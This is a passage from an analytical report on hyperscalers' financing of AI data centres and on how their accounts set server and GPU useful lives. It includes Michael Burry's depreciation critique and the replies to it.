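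Under this arrangement, Meta doesn't report the venture's debt as its own. Meta can also decline to renew its lease and pay at most the guarantee, whereas an owner that no longer needs a data centre has to sell it or leave it idle. The venture is therefore firm evidence that the building will exist, because investors have already put up the money, but weaker evidence that Meta will be using it in the mid-2030s.

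The Louisiana budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta will have to buy the servers separately, and that spending should appear in its accounts as usual. If the rent dates are a good guide to when the sites open, Texas could add to Meta's computing power in 2028, and Louisiana mostly after that.

### Paying for it

Until recently, the four largest hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses generated and have plenty left over. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion for the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of that fall came after June, when the 12-month figure was still $150.6 billion. Another quarterly fall as large would take it below zero.

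Amazon is the weakest of the four on this measure. D'Innocenzio reports that it spent $42.4 billion more than it generated over the 12 months. Alphabet had $19.7 billion left over, which implies about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta together. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, but that was after it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and added $3.2 billion to inventory, partly for the TPU systems it sells. Without those two items, it would have come close to breaking even. To meet its guidance, Alphabet needs to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in $42.3 billion again, it will be $21–31 billion short.

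Alphabet has already raised far more than that, about $147 billion in nine months. It issued $56.2 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, along with $30.5 billion of common shares and $19.1 billion of preferred shares that will convert into common ones, according to its June report. Rijo reports another $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter. One of Alphabet's listed bonds matures in 2126. The company also stopped share buybacks, on which it had spent $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

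Alphabet did not need to borrow all this to build data centres. Over the nine months its operations generated $127.1 billion, about $5 billion less than its capital spending. In the first half of the year it also spent $33.7 billion, mostly on acquisitions, and $22.1 billion on stakes that don't trade publicly. Much of the rest went into its reserves. The borrowing is better evidence about the next few years than about 2026, because Alphabet raised the money while investors were willing to provide it, before most of its purchase commitments fell due.

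Meta had about $81 billion of long-term debt at the end of September, a tenth of the combined total of its purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started. Another large claim on its cash is a $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico court imposed in October and Meta intends to appeal, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

Moody's, a credit-rating agency, warned in July 2026 that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It estimated that the six together had about $460 billion of direct debt. The leases in the table above, which are not yet debt, come to more than twice that. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that Moody's still considered the balance sheets of the four largest companies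 very strong. Oracle was the exception, with a Moody's rating two notches above junk and a negative outlook. S&P Global had cut Oracle to one notch above junk in June.

The risk that borrowing limits pose to a forecast of computing power therefore varies by company. The four largest companies could borrow much more before lenders stopped them, although their shareholders might object sooner. Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, has less room to borrow. Borrowing costs might force a company in its position to delay data centres even if its customers still wanted them.

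### Contracts with customers

The companies' main answer to such worries is that customers have already signed up for the capacity. Amazon had $578 billion of customer commitments at the end of September, mostly for AWS, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). That is about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. Alphabet had a revenue backlog of $567.7 billion, more than four years of Google Cloud revenue at the current rate. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue has doubled to $31 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

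Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, made a similar case on the July earnings call. She said that demand still far exceeded supply and that Microsoft's varied customers and its own products spread the risk, according to statementdog's summary of the call, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

This answer works better for some companies than for others. Amazon's customers have committed to spend more with it than the $419 billion of purchases and leases listed in its notes. Alphabet's backlog covers only about half of its commitments, so it is relying on future customers and its own use of the chips for the rest. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, which customers don't buy years in advance, so it is relying on the profits it expects from AI, most of which are not backed by signed contracts.

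The value of a customer's promise also depends on whether the customer can pay. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted commercial revenue, or roughly $280 billion. OpenAI can pay that much only if its own revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding it. OpenAI also has large contracts with other suppliers, so its trouble raising money could affect several hyperscalers at once.

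Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. At the same time, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion. If both invest the maximum, their investments will equal half the value of the contract. Telecom equipment makers also financed their customers in the boom of the late 1990s.

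Alphabet has similar ties to Crux AI, which Google partly owns. Crux AI accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), only 3% of the total. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, under which it would have to pay some of the bills if the tenants didn't. The guarantees help developers borrow and build, but Alphabet could end up paying for capacity that isn't included in its purchase commitments or leases.

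Demand that suppliers help fund can still be real. Anthropic will use the capacity it buys from Microsoft, and most of the money for a $30 billion contract has to come from somewhere other than Microsoft. But these contracts are poor independent evidence of demand, because Microsoft's orders, Anthropic's promise to pay and Nvidia's investment all depend on the same expectation of AI revenue. If that expectation proves wrong, they could all fall through together.

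Having a few large customers does make frontier AI easier to forecast, though. Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic show that a large part of the new capacity will go to companies that train frontier models, which is otherwise hard to establish from a hyperscaler's accounts. A customer's failure is much more likely to reduce the world's computing power if it happens before the supplier has bought the servers, because the supplier can rent servers that are already running to someone else.

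### What is firm for 2027 and 2028

The best evidence about AI compute in 2027 is the assets that companies already have but haven't put into use. At Alphabet, these reached $145.3 billion at the end of September, up from $122.8 billion in June. The total includes unfinished buildings as well as servers, but Alphabet has already acquired these assets and has every reason to put them into use.

Payments due in 2027 are nearly as good a guide to spending. Meta's $121.4 billion is 87% of the midpoint of its capital spending guidance for 2026. Alphabet's $213.4 billion, due in the 12 months to September 2027, is slightly more than its guidance for this year. Both figures include items other than capital spending, such as energy and rented capacity, and Alphabet's also includes open orders that it may be able to cancel. Even so, they make a collapse in either company's spending in 2027 unlikely.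 They don't establish that the four companies will spend the $1 trillion Fitzgerald expects, because much of the increase from this year's level still depends on orders that the companies have yet to place or could still withdraw.

Deliveries can also slip on firm orders. Buyers generally pay on delivery, so a memory shortage or a late building can push both the payment and the capacity into the following year, as happened to Microsoft this autumn.

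Most of the evidence for 2028 concerns buildings. Meta's July leases, its Texas project and Oracle's leases should all provide space by then, if the sites open on time. Buildings and power take longer to arrange than servers, so a company that hasn't secured them by now will struggle to add much capacity in 2028. But the companies can wait until 2027 to decide how many chips to install in the buildings. Amazon has $25.2 billion of equipment contracts for 2028, about a ninth of its spending this year.

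Alphabet counts its supply agreements for 2029 and after at their maximum. Where the contracts let it buy less, the agreements are more like options than orders. Microsoft's leases are the hardest to interpret, because some will begin in the next two years, some won't begin until 2033, and some may never begin if their conditions aren't met. Until Microsoft publishes a schedule, the $329.1 billion is good evidence that it intends to keep expanding, but is of little use for estimating its capacity in any particular year.

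## Server lifetimes in company accounts

Contracts and leases show how much equipment is coming, but the amount running in 2028 also depends on how long companies keep their existing machines. Companies publish their own estimate of this as the useful life in their accounts, which their auditors have to accept.

In early 2020 Microsoft and Alphabet assumed a server would last three years, and both now assume up to six. The table lists changes to assumed server lifetimes since then, with the first-year effect on pre-tax profit that each company disclosed. "Review" means the company gave no reason beyond having reassessed its equipment.

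| Effective from | Company | Assumed server life | Stated reason | Effect on profit, first year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2020 | Amazon | 3 → 4 years | Better hardware, software and data-centre design | +$2.7 billion |
| July 2020 | Microsoft | 3 → 4 years | Review | +$2.7 billion |
| January 2021 | Alphabet | 3 → 4 years | Review | +$2.6 billion |
| January 2022 | Amazon | 4 → 5 years | Better hardware, software and data-centre design | +$3.6 billion |
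| 2022–2023 | Meta | 4 → 5 years, in steps | Review | – |
| June 2022 | Oracle | 4 → 5 years | Review | +$0.4 billion |
| July 2022 | Microsoft | 4 → 6 years | More efficient software, better technology | +$3.7 billion |
| January 2023 | Alphabet | 4 → 6 years | Review | +$3.9 billion |
| January 2023 | CoreWeave | 5 → 6 years | – | +$0.02 billion |
| January 2024 | Amazon | 5 → 6 years | Better hardware, software and data-centre design | +$3.2 billion |
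| June 2024 | Oracle | 5 → 6 years | Review | +$0.7 billion |
| January 2025 | Amazon | 6 → 5 years, for a subset | Faster technical change, especially in AI | −$1.4 billion |
| January 2025 | Meta | 5 → 5.5 years, for most | Review | +$2.9 billion |

Amazon is the only one of these companies that has shortened a server life. It had lengthened its server lives three times, according to theCUBE Research, and it partly reversed the last extension after one year. The company attributed this to the "increased pace of technology development, particularly in the area of artificial intelligence". It also decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, which led to about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024 and an expected $600 million more in 2025 (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*).

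Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers in the same month. The change added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta started from a shorter life than Amazon, so although the two companies moved in opposite directions, they ended up with similar lifetimes of five to six years at Amazon and five to five and a half at Meta.

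In 2026, no hyperscaler appears to have changed the useful life it assigns to its servers. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) reviewed the latest annual reports in October and found no new changes at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet or Microsoft. Microsoft's July change, reported by PYMNTS, was to the useful life of its buildings. Hudson Labs' list of recent changes has no new entry for Oracle, but it shows several smaller companies still lengthening their server lives. DigitalOcean, a small cloud provider, and Fastly, which delivers web content, both went from five years to six.

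Neoclouds are a useful comparison because AI chips make up most of their equipment. CoreWeave and Nebius run similar businesses with similar Nvidia chips, but CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, while Nebius used four in its 2025 accounts. CoreWeave moved from five years to six in January 2023, when it owned so little equipment that the extra year saved it only $20 million.

### One life for many kinds of equipment

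In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article for the financial-reporting site The Footnotes Analyst, Cooper (2026) finds the companies' estimates reasonable. He is more concerned about two features of US accounting rules that make depreciation hard to interpret even when the estimates are right.

International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, so an airline may use one period for an aircraft's frame and another for its engines. US rules do not require this, so a company can group the accelerators, ordinary processors, cables and switches in a rack and apply one life to them all, even if it expects to replace the accelerators first.

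Suppose a company buys a $600 rack. Half the money goes on accelerators that it expects to use for four years, and half on other equipment that it expects to use for eight. If it depreciates the two parts separately, it charges $112.50 a year for the first four years ($75 for the accelerators and $37.50 for the rest) and $37.50 a year for the next four. If it instead depreciates everything over the average life of six years, it charges $100 a year. Its charges in the first four years are then 11% lower, and an outsider who reads "six years" in the accounts will overestimate the life of the accelerators by two years.

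The published asset categories are broad. Amazon's 2025 annual report gives a single range of five to six years for servers and networking equipment, according to the table reproduced by edgar.tools. Microsoft's range is two to six years. Alphabet reports "technical infrastructure" as one item on its balance sheet. About 60% of it is servers and network equipment, according to edgar.tools (2026), and the rest is mostly data-centre land and buildings.

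Under US rules, a company must write down equipment if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and disposing of the equipment is less than its book value. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that this test usually applies to groups of assets. An unprofitable batch of old chips in a profitable group can therefore avoid a write-down, so the lack of write-downs so far is only weak evidence that old chips are still profitable.

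### New estimates apply only from then on

The second feature is that a company doesn't go back and correct past years when it changes a useful life. US rules treat the change as a new estimate, so the company spreads whatever book value is left over the years that now remain:

new yearly charge = remaining book value ÷ (new life − age)

A $600 server with a four-year life depreciates by $150 a year, so its book value after two years is $300. If the company then extends the server's total life to six years, it spreads that $300 over the remaining four years.

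| Yearly charge on a $600 server | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-year life | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 | $0 | $0 |
| Six-year life from the start | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Four-year life, extended to six after year 2 | $150 | $150 | $75 | $75 | $75 | $75 |

Depreciation on the extended server is $75 a year, less than the $100 it would have been if the company had assumed a six-year life from the start. For a while after an extension, depreciation is therefore lower than it would be under either the old life or the new one. It later rises without another policy change, because each new server is depreciated at the full $100 a year. In years 5 and 6 the extension lowers profit, because under the old life the server would already have been fully depreciated.

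Meta's saving from its 2025 extension of server lifetimes shrank over the year. The company calculated the effect only for equipment already in service at the end of 2024. The saving was $1.58 billion in the first half of the year, about $0.71 billion in the third quarter and about $0.63 billion in the fourth. It probably fell because more of the old servers had passed the date when their depreciation would otherwise have ended.

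Amazon's figures, by contrast, rose each quarter because they also counted equipment bought during the year. The shorter equipment life added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025, $280 million in the second, $392 million in the third and about $510 million in the fourth. In February 2025 Amazon had expected the change to cost about $0.7 billion on the equipment it already owned. The full cost was $1.4 billion, so about half of it probably came from new purchases.

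The two companies' totals are hard to compare because they counted different things. Clapham (2025), in *Amazon's AI Reality Check*, asked how Meta could gain $2.9 billion by adding six months to server lifetimes when Amazon, with far more equipment, lost only about $1 billion by removing twelve. Part of the answer is that Amazon changed the lifetimes of only a subset of its equipment, while Meta changed them for most of its own.

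Another part may be that some of Meta's servers gained more than six months. Meta's annual report for 2024 gave a range of four to five years, so any server that moved from four years to five and a half gained eighteen months. The size of the saving supports this. With the ages of Meta's servers roughly estimated from the fleet's yearly growth, a move from exactly five years to five and a half would have saved between $1.3 billion and $2 billion, well short of what Meta reported.

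### What an outsider can calculate

Dividing the original cost of a company's equipment by the yearly depreciation on it gives the average life that the accounts imply:

implied life = average gross value of the equipment ÷ yearly depreciation on it

Meta is the best large company to try this on because it lists servers and network assets separately from buildings and has published the depreciation on them. Amazon's equipment figure mixes servers with trucks, aircraft and robots. The table uses year-end values from Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment* and edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). The depreciation figures for 2022 to 2024 are those Clapham quotes from Meta's annual report.

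| Year | Average gross servers and network assets | Depreciation on them | Implied life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $30.0 billion | $5.3 billion | 5.7 years |
| 2023 | $40.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 5.5 years |
| 2024 | $57.6 billion | $11.3 billion | 5.1 years |
| 2025 | $83.2 billion | about $13 billion (estimate) | about 6.3 years |

The 2025 depreciation is an estimate. It is Meta's total depreciation and amortisation, about $18.3 billion, minus about $5 billion for buildings and everything else, assuming those charges grew in line with the underlying assets.

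The implied life was above the stated four to five years in 2023 and 2024, and it fell from 2022 to 2024 even though Meta lengthened its stated life or left it unchanged over that period. Old servers probably explain much of this. A server that Meta has fully written off but still runs adds to the numerator but not the denominator, which raises the implied life. Such servers became a smaller share of the total as Meta bought more equipment, so this effect shrank. If they made up 10% of the total value in 2024, the implied life of the rest was 4.6 years, compared with 5.1 for the total.

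The timing of purchases is another source of error. Meta's servers and network assets grew by 46% in 2024, and the average of the two year-end values is accurate only if the growth was steady. The implied life would be 6.0 years if all the growth had come on the first day of the year, and 4.1 years if it had all come on the last. Neither extreme is realistic, but an error of half a year is plausible.

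In 2025 the implied life rose by more than a year, although Meta had added only half a year to the life of most of its servers. Adding the $2.9 billion that this change saved back to depreciation brings the implied life down to about 5.1 years, the same as in 2024. So nearly all of the rise came from the change, and it was larger because Meta applied the new estimate only to later depreciation, without revising earlier years.

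The calculation can therefore rule out a life of three years or ten, but it can't distinguish five from six. It is much less accurate if the accounts don't separate servers from other property. Using all of Meta's property for 2024 gives an implied life of about nine and a half years, because the total includes buildings, land and $26.8 billion of construction in progress. Usvyatsky notes in National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) that companies don't depreciate unfinished assets, so a building boom makes the property's life look longer than it is.

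Outsiders can also estimate retirements from accumulated depreciation, the total a company has charged so far on the assets it still holds. This total rises with each year's charge and falls when the company removes an asset from its books. Meta's was $43.3 billion at the end of 2024. Adding the $18.3 billion charged in 2025 gives $61.6 billion, but the balance at the end of that year was $57.3 billion. Meta therefore removed assets on which it had already charged about $4.3 billion in depreciation.

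If Meta had fully depreciated those assets, they originally cost about $4.3 billion, or 6% of the value of its servers and network assets at the start of the year. If it had depreciated them by only half, they cost about $8.6 billion. The estimate covers every kind of property, and because it is a small difference between large numbers, a modest error in depreciation would change it a lot. It gives no sign that Meta was retiring its older machines on a large scale, but it doesn't show which ones Meta kept.

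The original cost of the machines Amazon retired early is harder to estimate. Amazon's charges for retiring them, including those it expected for 2025, came to about $1.5 billion, which was roughly their remaining book value. The machines originally cost about $4.5 billion if they had two years of their six-year life left, or about $9 billion if they had one.

Amazon's disclosed cost of shortening equipment lives is more informative, because it allows a rough estimate of how much equipment is in the "subset". Moving a new machine from a six-year life to a five-year one raises its yearly depreciation from a sixth of its cost to a fifth, a difference of one thirtieth. If all the equipment is new, its total cost is therefore 30 times the extra yearly depreciation. On that basis, the figures for the first quarter of 2025 imply about $26 billion of equipment, and those for the fourth quarter about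 $60 billion. Both estimates are probably too high, because the change adds more depreciation per dollar of original cost for older machines.

The increase of about $35 billion between the two quarters is more reliable than either total, because it should come mostly from new purchases. It equals more than a third of AWS's total investment in 2025, including buildings. Amazon has evidently been assigning the five-year life to a large part of its new computing equipment, as one would expect if the subset is mainly AI hardware, although Amazon has not said that it is.

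### What the lives reveal about AI chips

None of the annual reports Sean examined lists GPUs separately, and no large cloud company is known to publish a useful life for accelerators alone. The closest figures are five years for a subset of Amazon's equipment, six years at CoreWeave and four at Nebius.

The six-year figures at Microsoft and Alphabet are weaker evidence of how long GPUs last than they appear, because both companies adopted them before they owned AI chips at anything near today's scale. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) argues that the extensions of 2022 to 2024 were estimates for whole server fleets, many of them consisting mostly of ordinary processors. On her account, the companies kept the lifetime they had set for those fleets as they filled their data centres with GPUs, and never decided that a GPU itself lasts six years.

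Companies may also lack the evidence to change their estimates of how long servers last. A new estimate, whether longer or shorter, has to stand up to an audit. Companies only began installing Nvidia's H100 in large numbers in 2023, so even the oldest big H100 fleets are under four years old, and none has reached five or six. A finance department that privately expects its chips to last four years could reasonably wait for more data before changing its estimate.

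In December 2025 Usvyatsky expected companies that depreciate GPUs over six years to follow Amazon and shorten that period. Alphabet and Microsoft have each published an annual report since then, and neither has shortened it. Both had a year of Amazon's example and rapidly growing AI fleets to prompt a review, so the lack of a change suggests that their older equipment has not yet made a new estimate necessary. Alphabet warns in its risk factors that "expected technology advancements" could change how long its equipment is useful, but it does not specify when or by how much.

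Amazon's reversal is better evidence, since the company gave AI as its reason and accepted lower profits. Amazon may expect AI chips to go out of date sooner, or it may expect AI to displace ordinary servers, because a data centre short of power can earn more by replacing old machines with accelerators. The early retirements fit either explanation, but only the first concerns the useful life of AI chips.

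Even the shorter life is fairly long. Amazon expects equipment it installed in 2025 to be useful until 2030, by which time Nvidia will have released several newer generations of chips. Clapham finds it hard to believe that such equipment "will still be current" by then, but a chip that is no longer current is still within its useful life if it can move from training large models to running small ones.

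The accounts don't show that kind of decline, because straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year. Companies use this method by convention, since US rules also allow one that charges more in the early years.

Two companies may assign servers different useful lives even if they agree about how the hardware ages, Cooper points out, because expected resale prices also affect the annual depreciation charge. A company that expects to sell a $600 server for $300 after three years charges $100 a year, the same as one that expects to run it for six years and get nothing for it. Rajgopal has called on Meta to publish a table of its chip fleet that investors can audit, which would resolve much more of the uncertainty than another revision of the useful life.

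For now, the accounts support a working range of about four to six years for the life of AI chips and give little basis for a narrower one. While spending is growing quickly, this uncertainty has a limited effect on forecasts of computing power. At the 72% yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, equipment between four and six years old makes up only about 8% of spending over the past six years, and a smaller share of computing power because newer chips do more per dollar. If spending levelled off, those two years of purchases would be a third of the total, and assuming a life of four years rather than six would change the forecast much more.

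## Incentives behind lifetime estimates and the dispute over profits

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by assuming that their servers last longer than they do. He called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Fortune, 2025). He estimated that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would overstate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

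Burry estimates the economic life of AI chips at two to three years, while most of the companies use five or six in their accounts. Nvidia used to release a new generation every 18 to 24 months and now releases one about every year. He argues that if each generation does far more work for the same power, owners will soon have little reason to keep running the old chips.

### Reconstructing the $176 billion

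Burry's posts gave the total but not the equipment purchases behind it. Parker, in *The Useful Life Question*, advises investors not to adopt the figure without a model that links each company's purchases to its depreciation schedule. A simplified version shows what the figure requires. For equipment that enters use at the start of a year:

understatement = cost × (share charged by the end of 2028 at the true life − share charged at the assumed life)

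If servers last three years but the accounts assume six, then by the end of 2028 a company will have charged only half the cost of servers that entered use in January 2026, when it should have charged all of it. The gap is a third of the cost for servers that entered use in January 2027 and a sixth for those from January 2028. Together, the three gaps equal the cost of one year's servers if the company spends the same amount each year, so three yearly batches costing $176 billion each would produce exactly Burry's total. The table shows how the total changes with the servers' true life.

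| True life | Understatement if accounts assume six years | If accounts assume five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | $264 billion | $229 billion |
| 3 years | $176 billion | $141 billion |
| 4 years | $88 billion | $53 billion |
| 5 years | $35 billion | none |
| 6 years | none | −$35 billion |

The volume of equipment is plausible. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $416 billion in 2025, and if 60% of that went on servers, they bought about $250 billion worth of them that year alone. So whether the figure is right depends on the assumed life of the equipment.

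Spending has also grown so much that a milder version of the accusation now gives a similar total. If the four companies' 2025 servers entered use in January 2026, and the companies buy about $440 billion of servers in each of 2026 and 2027, a three-year life implies that depreciation is understated by about $345 billion, and a four-year life by about $170 billion. These totals are rough. They are raised by including servers without AI chips, assuming every company uses a six-year life, and ignoring older machines that would already be written off under a shorter life. They are lowered by leaving out Oracle and any growth in 2027.

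Depreciation is understated only because purchases are growing. A company that buys $600 million of servers every year will eventually record $600 million a year in depreciation, whether it assumes the servers last three years or six. At the US federal tax rate of 21%, net profit changes by about a fifth less than depreciation does.

### The replies

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because of how long the chips have lasted and how heavily customers use them, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. A passage quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* says some companies lengthened their estimates after finding that GPUs stayed profitable longer than expected, in many cases for six years or more. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette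 Kress, told analysts that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation thanks to better software.

This evidence comes from actual use, which counts in its favour. But Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so even the oldest A100s were only about five and a half years old when Kress spoke in November 2025. She didn't say how many of the early chips were still in use or what they earned. Nvidia also benefits when buyers expect its chips to last.

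Rajgopal reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related argument at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, saying that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. If better software doubles the work an old chip does with the same power, the owner halves the energy cost of each piece of work without buying another chip. But new chips usually benefit from better software too, so it may extend the old chip's life without closing the gap between them.

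*The Depreciation Battleground* gives the fullest reply. It comes from MBI Deep Dives, which had worried about depreciation in early 2025 but then changed its view. The article expects chips to move to less demanding work as they age. The newest chips train frontier models, the previous generation runs models for users or fine-tunes them, and the oldest do bulk jobs. YouTube, for example, might process every new video overnight to improve search and recommendations. A 40-minute delay would hardly matter, and old GPUs that the company already owns can do the job more cheaply than ordinary processors.

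He also disputes Burry's reading of Nadella's podcast remark that he didn't want to "get stuck with massive scale of one generation". Burry took it as an admission that the six-year life is false. But Nadella was explaining that new chips need different power and cooling, which is a good reason to spread purchases over several generations even if every chip earns money for six years.

MBI Deep Dives partly agrees with Burry on one point. A chip probably earns most in its first years, but straight-line depreciation spreads its cost evenly. Suppose a $600 server brings in $200 in its first year, then $150, $100, $75, $50 and $25. Six years is the right life, but after three years the server has produced 75% of its income and the company has charged only 50% of its cost. Charging the cost in proportion to income would have lowered profit by $150 over those three years. A company can therefore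 estimate a server's life correctly and still report flattering profits during a boom.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that a chip can run for more than three years and that the newest chips are best for training frontier models. A central disagreement is whether there will be enough lighter work for the old ones. Past fleets were small, so owners needed only a little such work. At the 72% yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, companies spend about five times as much in one year as they did three years before. If growth then slows, ageing chips will make up a much larger share of the fleet, and their owners may have to compete for the same bulk jobs.

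How long a chip is worth running also depends on the power supply. If power is plentiful, an owner should run an old chip as long as it earns more than its running costs, because the purchase price is already spent. If power is scarce, the old chip also has to earn more than a new chip would with the same power, after subtracting the new chip's price. Morgan Stanley's accounting analysts assumed that GPUs last up to six years. DSHR's Blog (2026) calls this very generous, since chips more than two generations out of date would still have to earn enough to cover their power costs.

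The other dispute is over how long today's demand will last. In *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (May 2026), Burry accepted that demand for Nvidia's chips was strong but attributed it partly to "a training and benchmarking phase that will not last". A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) puts the true life of GPUs at one or two years and says demand for old H100s persists because AI companies use investors' money to subsidise their customers.

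The evidence so far has favoured the companies. Duprey (2026) writes in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that, by November 2026, the prices customers were paying to rent older chips had put "a stubborn crack" in Burry's case. Those prices are strong evidence against a two-year life, but weaker evidence about whether chips bought in 2026 will be worth running in 2031, because a shortage makes almost any working chip valuable.

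Some of the other evidence supporting the companies is partly circular because it depends on the disputed equipment lifetimes. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that AI computing brought in $25 billion outside China in the first quarter of 2026, more than the industry's $21 billion of depreciation, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. If all of that depreciation came from equipment depreciated over six years, a five-year life would raise it to about $25 billion and a four-year life to $31.5 billion. The revenue also has to cover power and staff.

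Rajgopal separates the accounting question from the questions of how much a company must spend just to keep its competitive position and whether its investments earn more than they cost to fund. A company can depreciate a chip correctly and still lose money on it, so Burry could be right that the companies are spending too much even if he is wrong about depreciation.

### What managers gain from a long life

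A longer estimated life raises reported profit at once, and investors may pay more for the shares. If a company's shares trade at 25 times its profit, an extra $1 billion of net profit adds $25 billion to its market value, provided investors take the profit at face value. Analysts can subtract the effect in the year of the change, because US rules require the company to disclose it then. This is harder in later years, when the company no longer has to update the figure.

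Executives' pay can add to the incentive. Microsoft has based part of its executives' cash bonuses on operating income, which a longer estimated server life directly raises. Amazon has paid its top executives mostly in shares that vest over time, so they gain from the higher profit only if it lifts the share price.

Lenders have less reason to rely on a borrower's accounts. The largest hyperscalers borrow mainly against their general ability to pay, but neoclouds such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions of dollars against their chips and customer contracts. Lenders who may have to sell the chips will want their own estimate of the chips' resale value, and can demand repayment well before the end of the useful life. The repayment schedule on such a loan may therefore be better evidence of a chip's life than the borrower's depreciation policy.

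Managers sometimes gain by taking charges early, because a large charge attracts little attention in a very good year and reduces the depreciation left for later years. Amazon took its $920 million of charges for early retirements in a quarter when it earned $20 billion, so this incentive could explain the timing of the retirements. It explains less well the shorter lifetime estimate that Amazon adopted at the same time, which has raised depreciation in every quarter since.

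Incentives also don't explain the hyperscalers' choices about server lives in 2026. Depreciation is rising quickly, so they have more to gain from a longer server life than ever, yet none appears to have adopted one. PYMNTS describes Microsoft's longer life for buildings as a way to soften the cost of its AI spending, but Microsoft left its servers at up to six years. Auditors might have resisted a longer server life, the companies may have feared the publicity after Burry's accusation, or they may believe their estimates. None has volunteered a shorter life either, and MBI Deep Dives doubts that any finance chief wants to take larger charges while investors are so focused on AI.

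### Evidence from accounting research

Research on other industries suggests that managers sometimes use depreciation to improve their results. In *Are Accruals during Initial Public Offerings Opportunistic?*, Teoh, Wong and Rao (1998) compared companies going public with similar companies that were not. When their depreciation policies differed, the newly listed companies more often had the policy that raised profit. But companies about to sell shares have an unusually strong motive to raise profit, so the result may not apply to companies that have been listed for decades.

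*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives about what a company might do if it were about to miss a profit target. Only 8% said it might change an accounting assumption, while 80% said it might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project. Executives may be reluctant to admit to changing assumptions, so 8% is probably too low. The spending figures matter more here because they suggest that higher depreciation could lead some companies to invest less.

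Jackson, Liu and Cecchini (2009), in *Economic Consequences of Firms' Depreciation Method Choice*, found that companies that charged more of an asset's cost in its early years invested more than companies that used straight-line depreciation. One possible reason is that managers dislike replacing a machine that still has a high book value, because they would have to report a loss. But companies that expect to replace equipment often may also choose faster depreciation, so the method may not cause the higher investment.

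### Auditors, regulators and tax

Auditors have to gather evidence that a useful life is reasonable, including by examining the data and assumptions management used. This rules out extreme estimates but leaves a wide range. In early 2025 auditors accepted both Amazon's shorter server lives and Meta's longer ones. The rules base useful life on how long each company expects to use its own machines, so companies that use them for different work can reasonably reach different estimates. Parker therefore goes too far in concluding that the flexibility of the estimate, rather than economics, explains the difference in profit.

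For the same reason, lengthening a useful life is not in itself fraud, as National Law Review points out. Regulators act when an estimate has no honest basis. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued former executives of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. It accused them of inflating profits by $1.7 billion, partly by assuming longer lives and unsupported resale values for garbage trucks. Nobody has published comparable evidence about hyperscalers' servers.

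US companies have no tax reason to prefer a long or a short life for servers in their accounts, because tax law sets its own schedule, which normally puts servers in a five-year class. In July 2025 Congress restored an immediate deduction for the full cost of most equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. A company that buys $600 million of servers can deduct the whole amount in the first year, which saves it $126 million at the 21% rate if it has enough taxable profit. If its accounts assume a six-year life, only $21 million of that saving reduces the tax expense in its first-year income statement. The company records the other $105 million as a liability for tax it expects to pay later.

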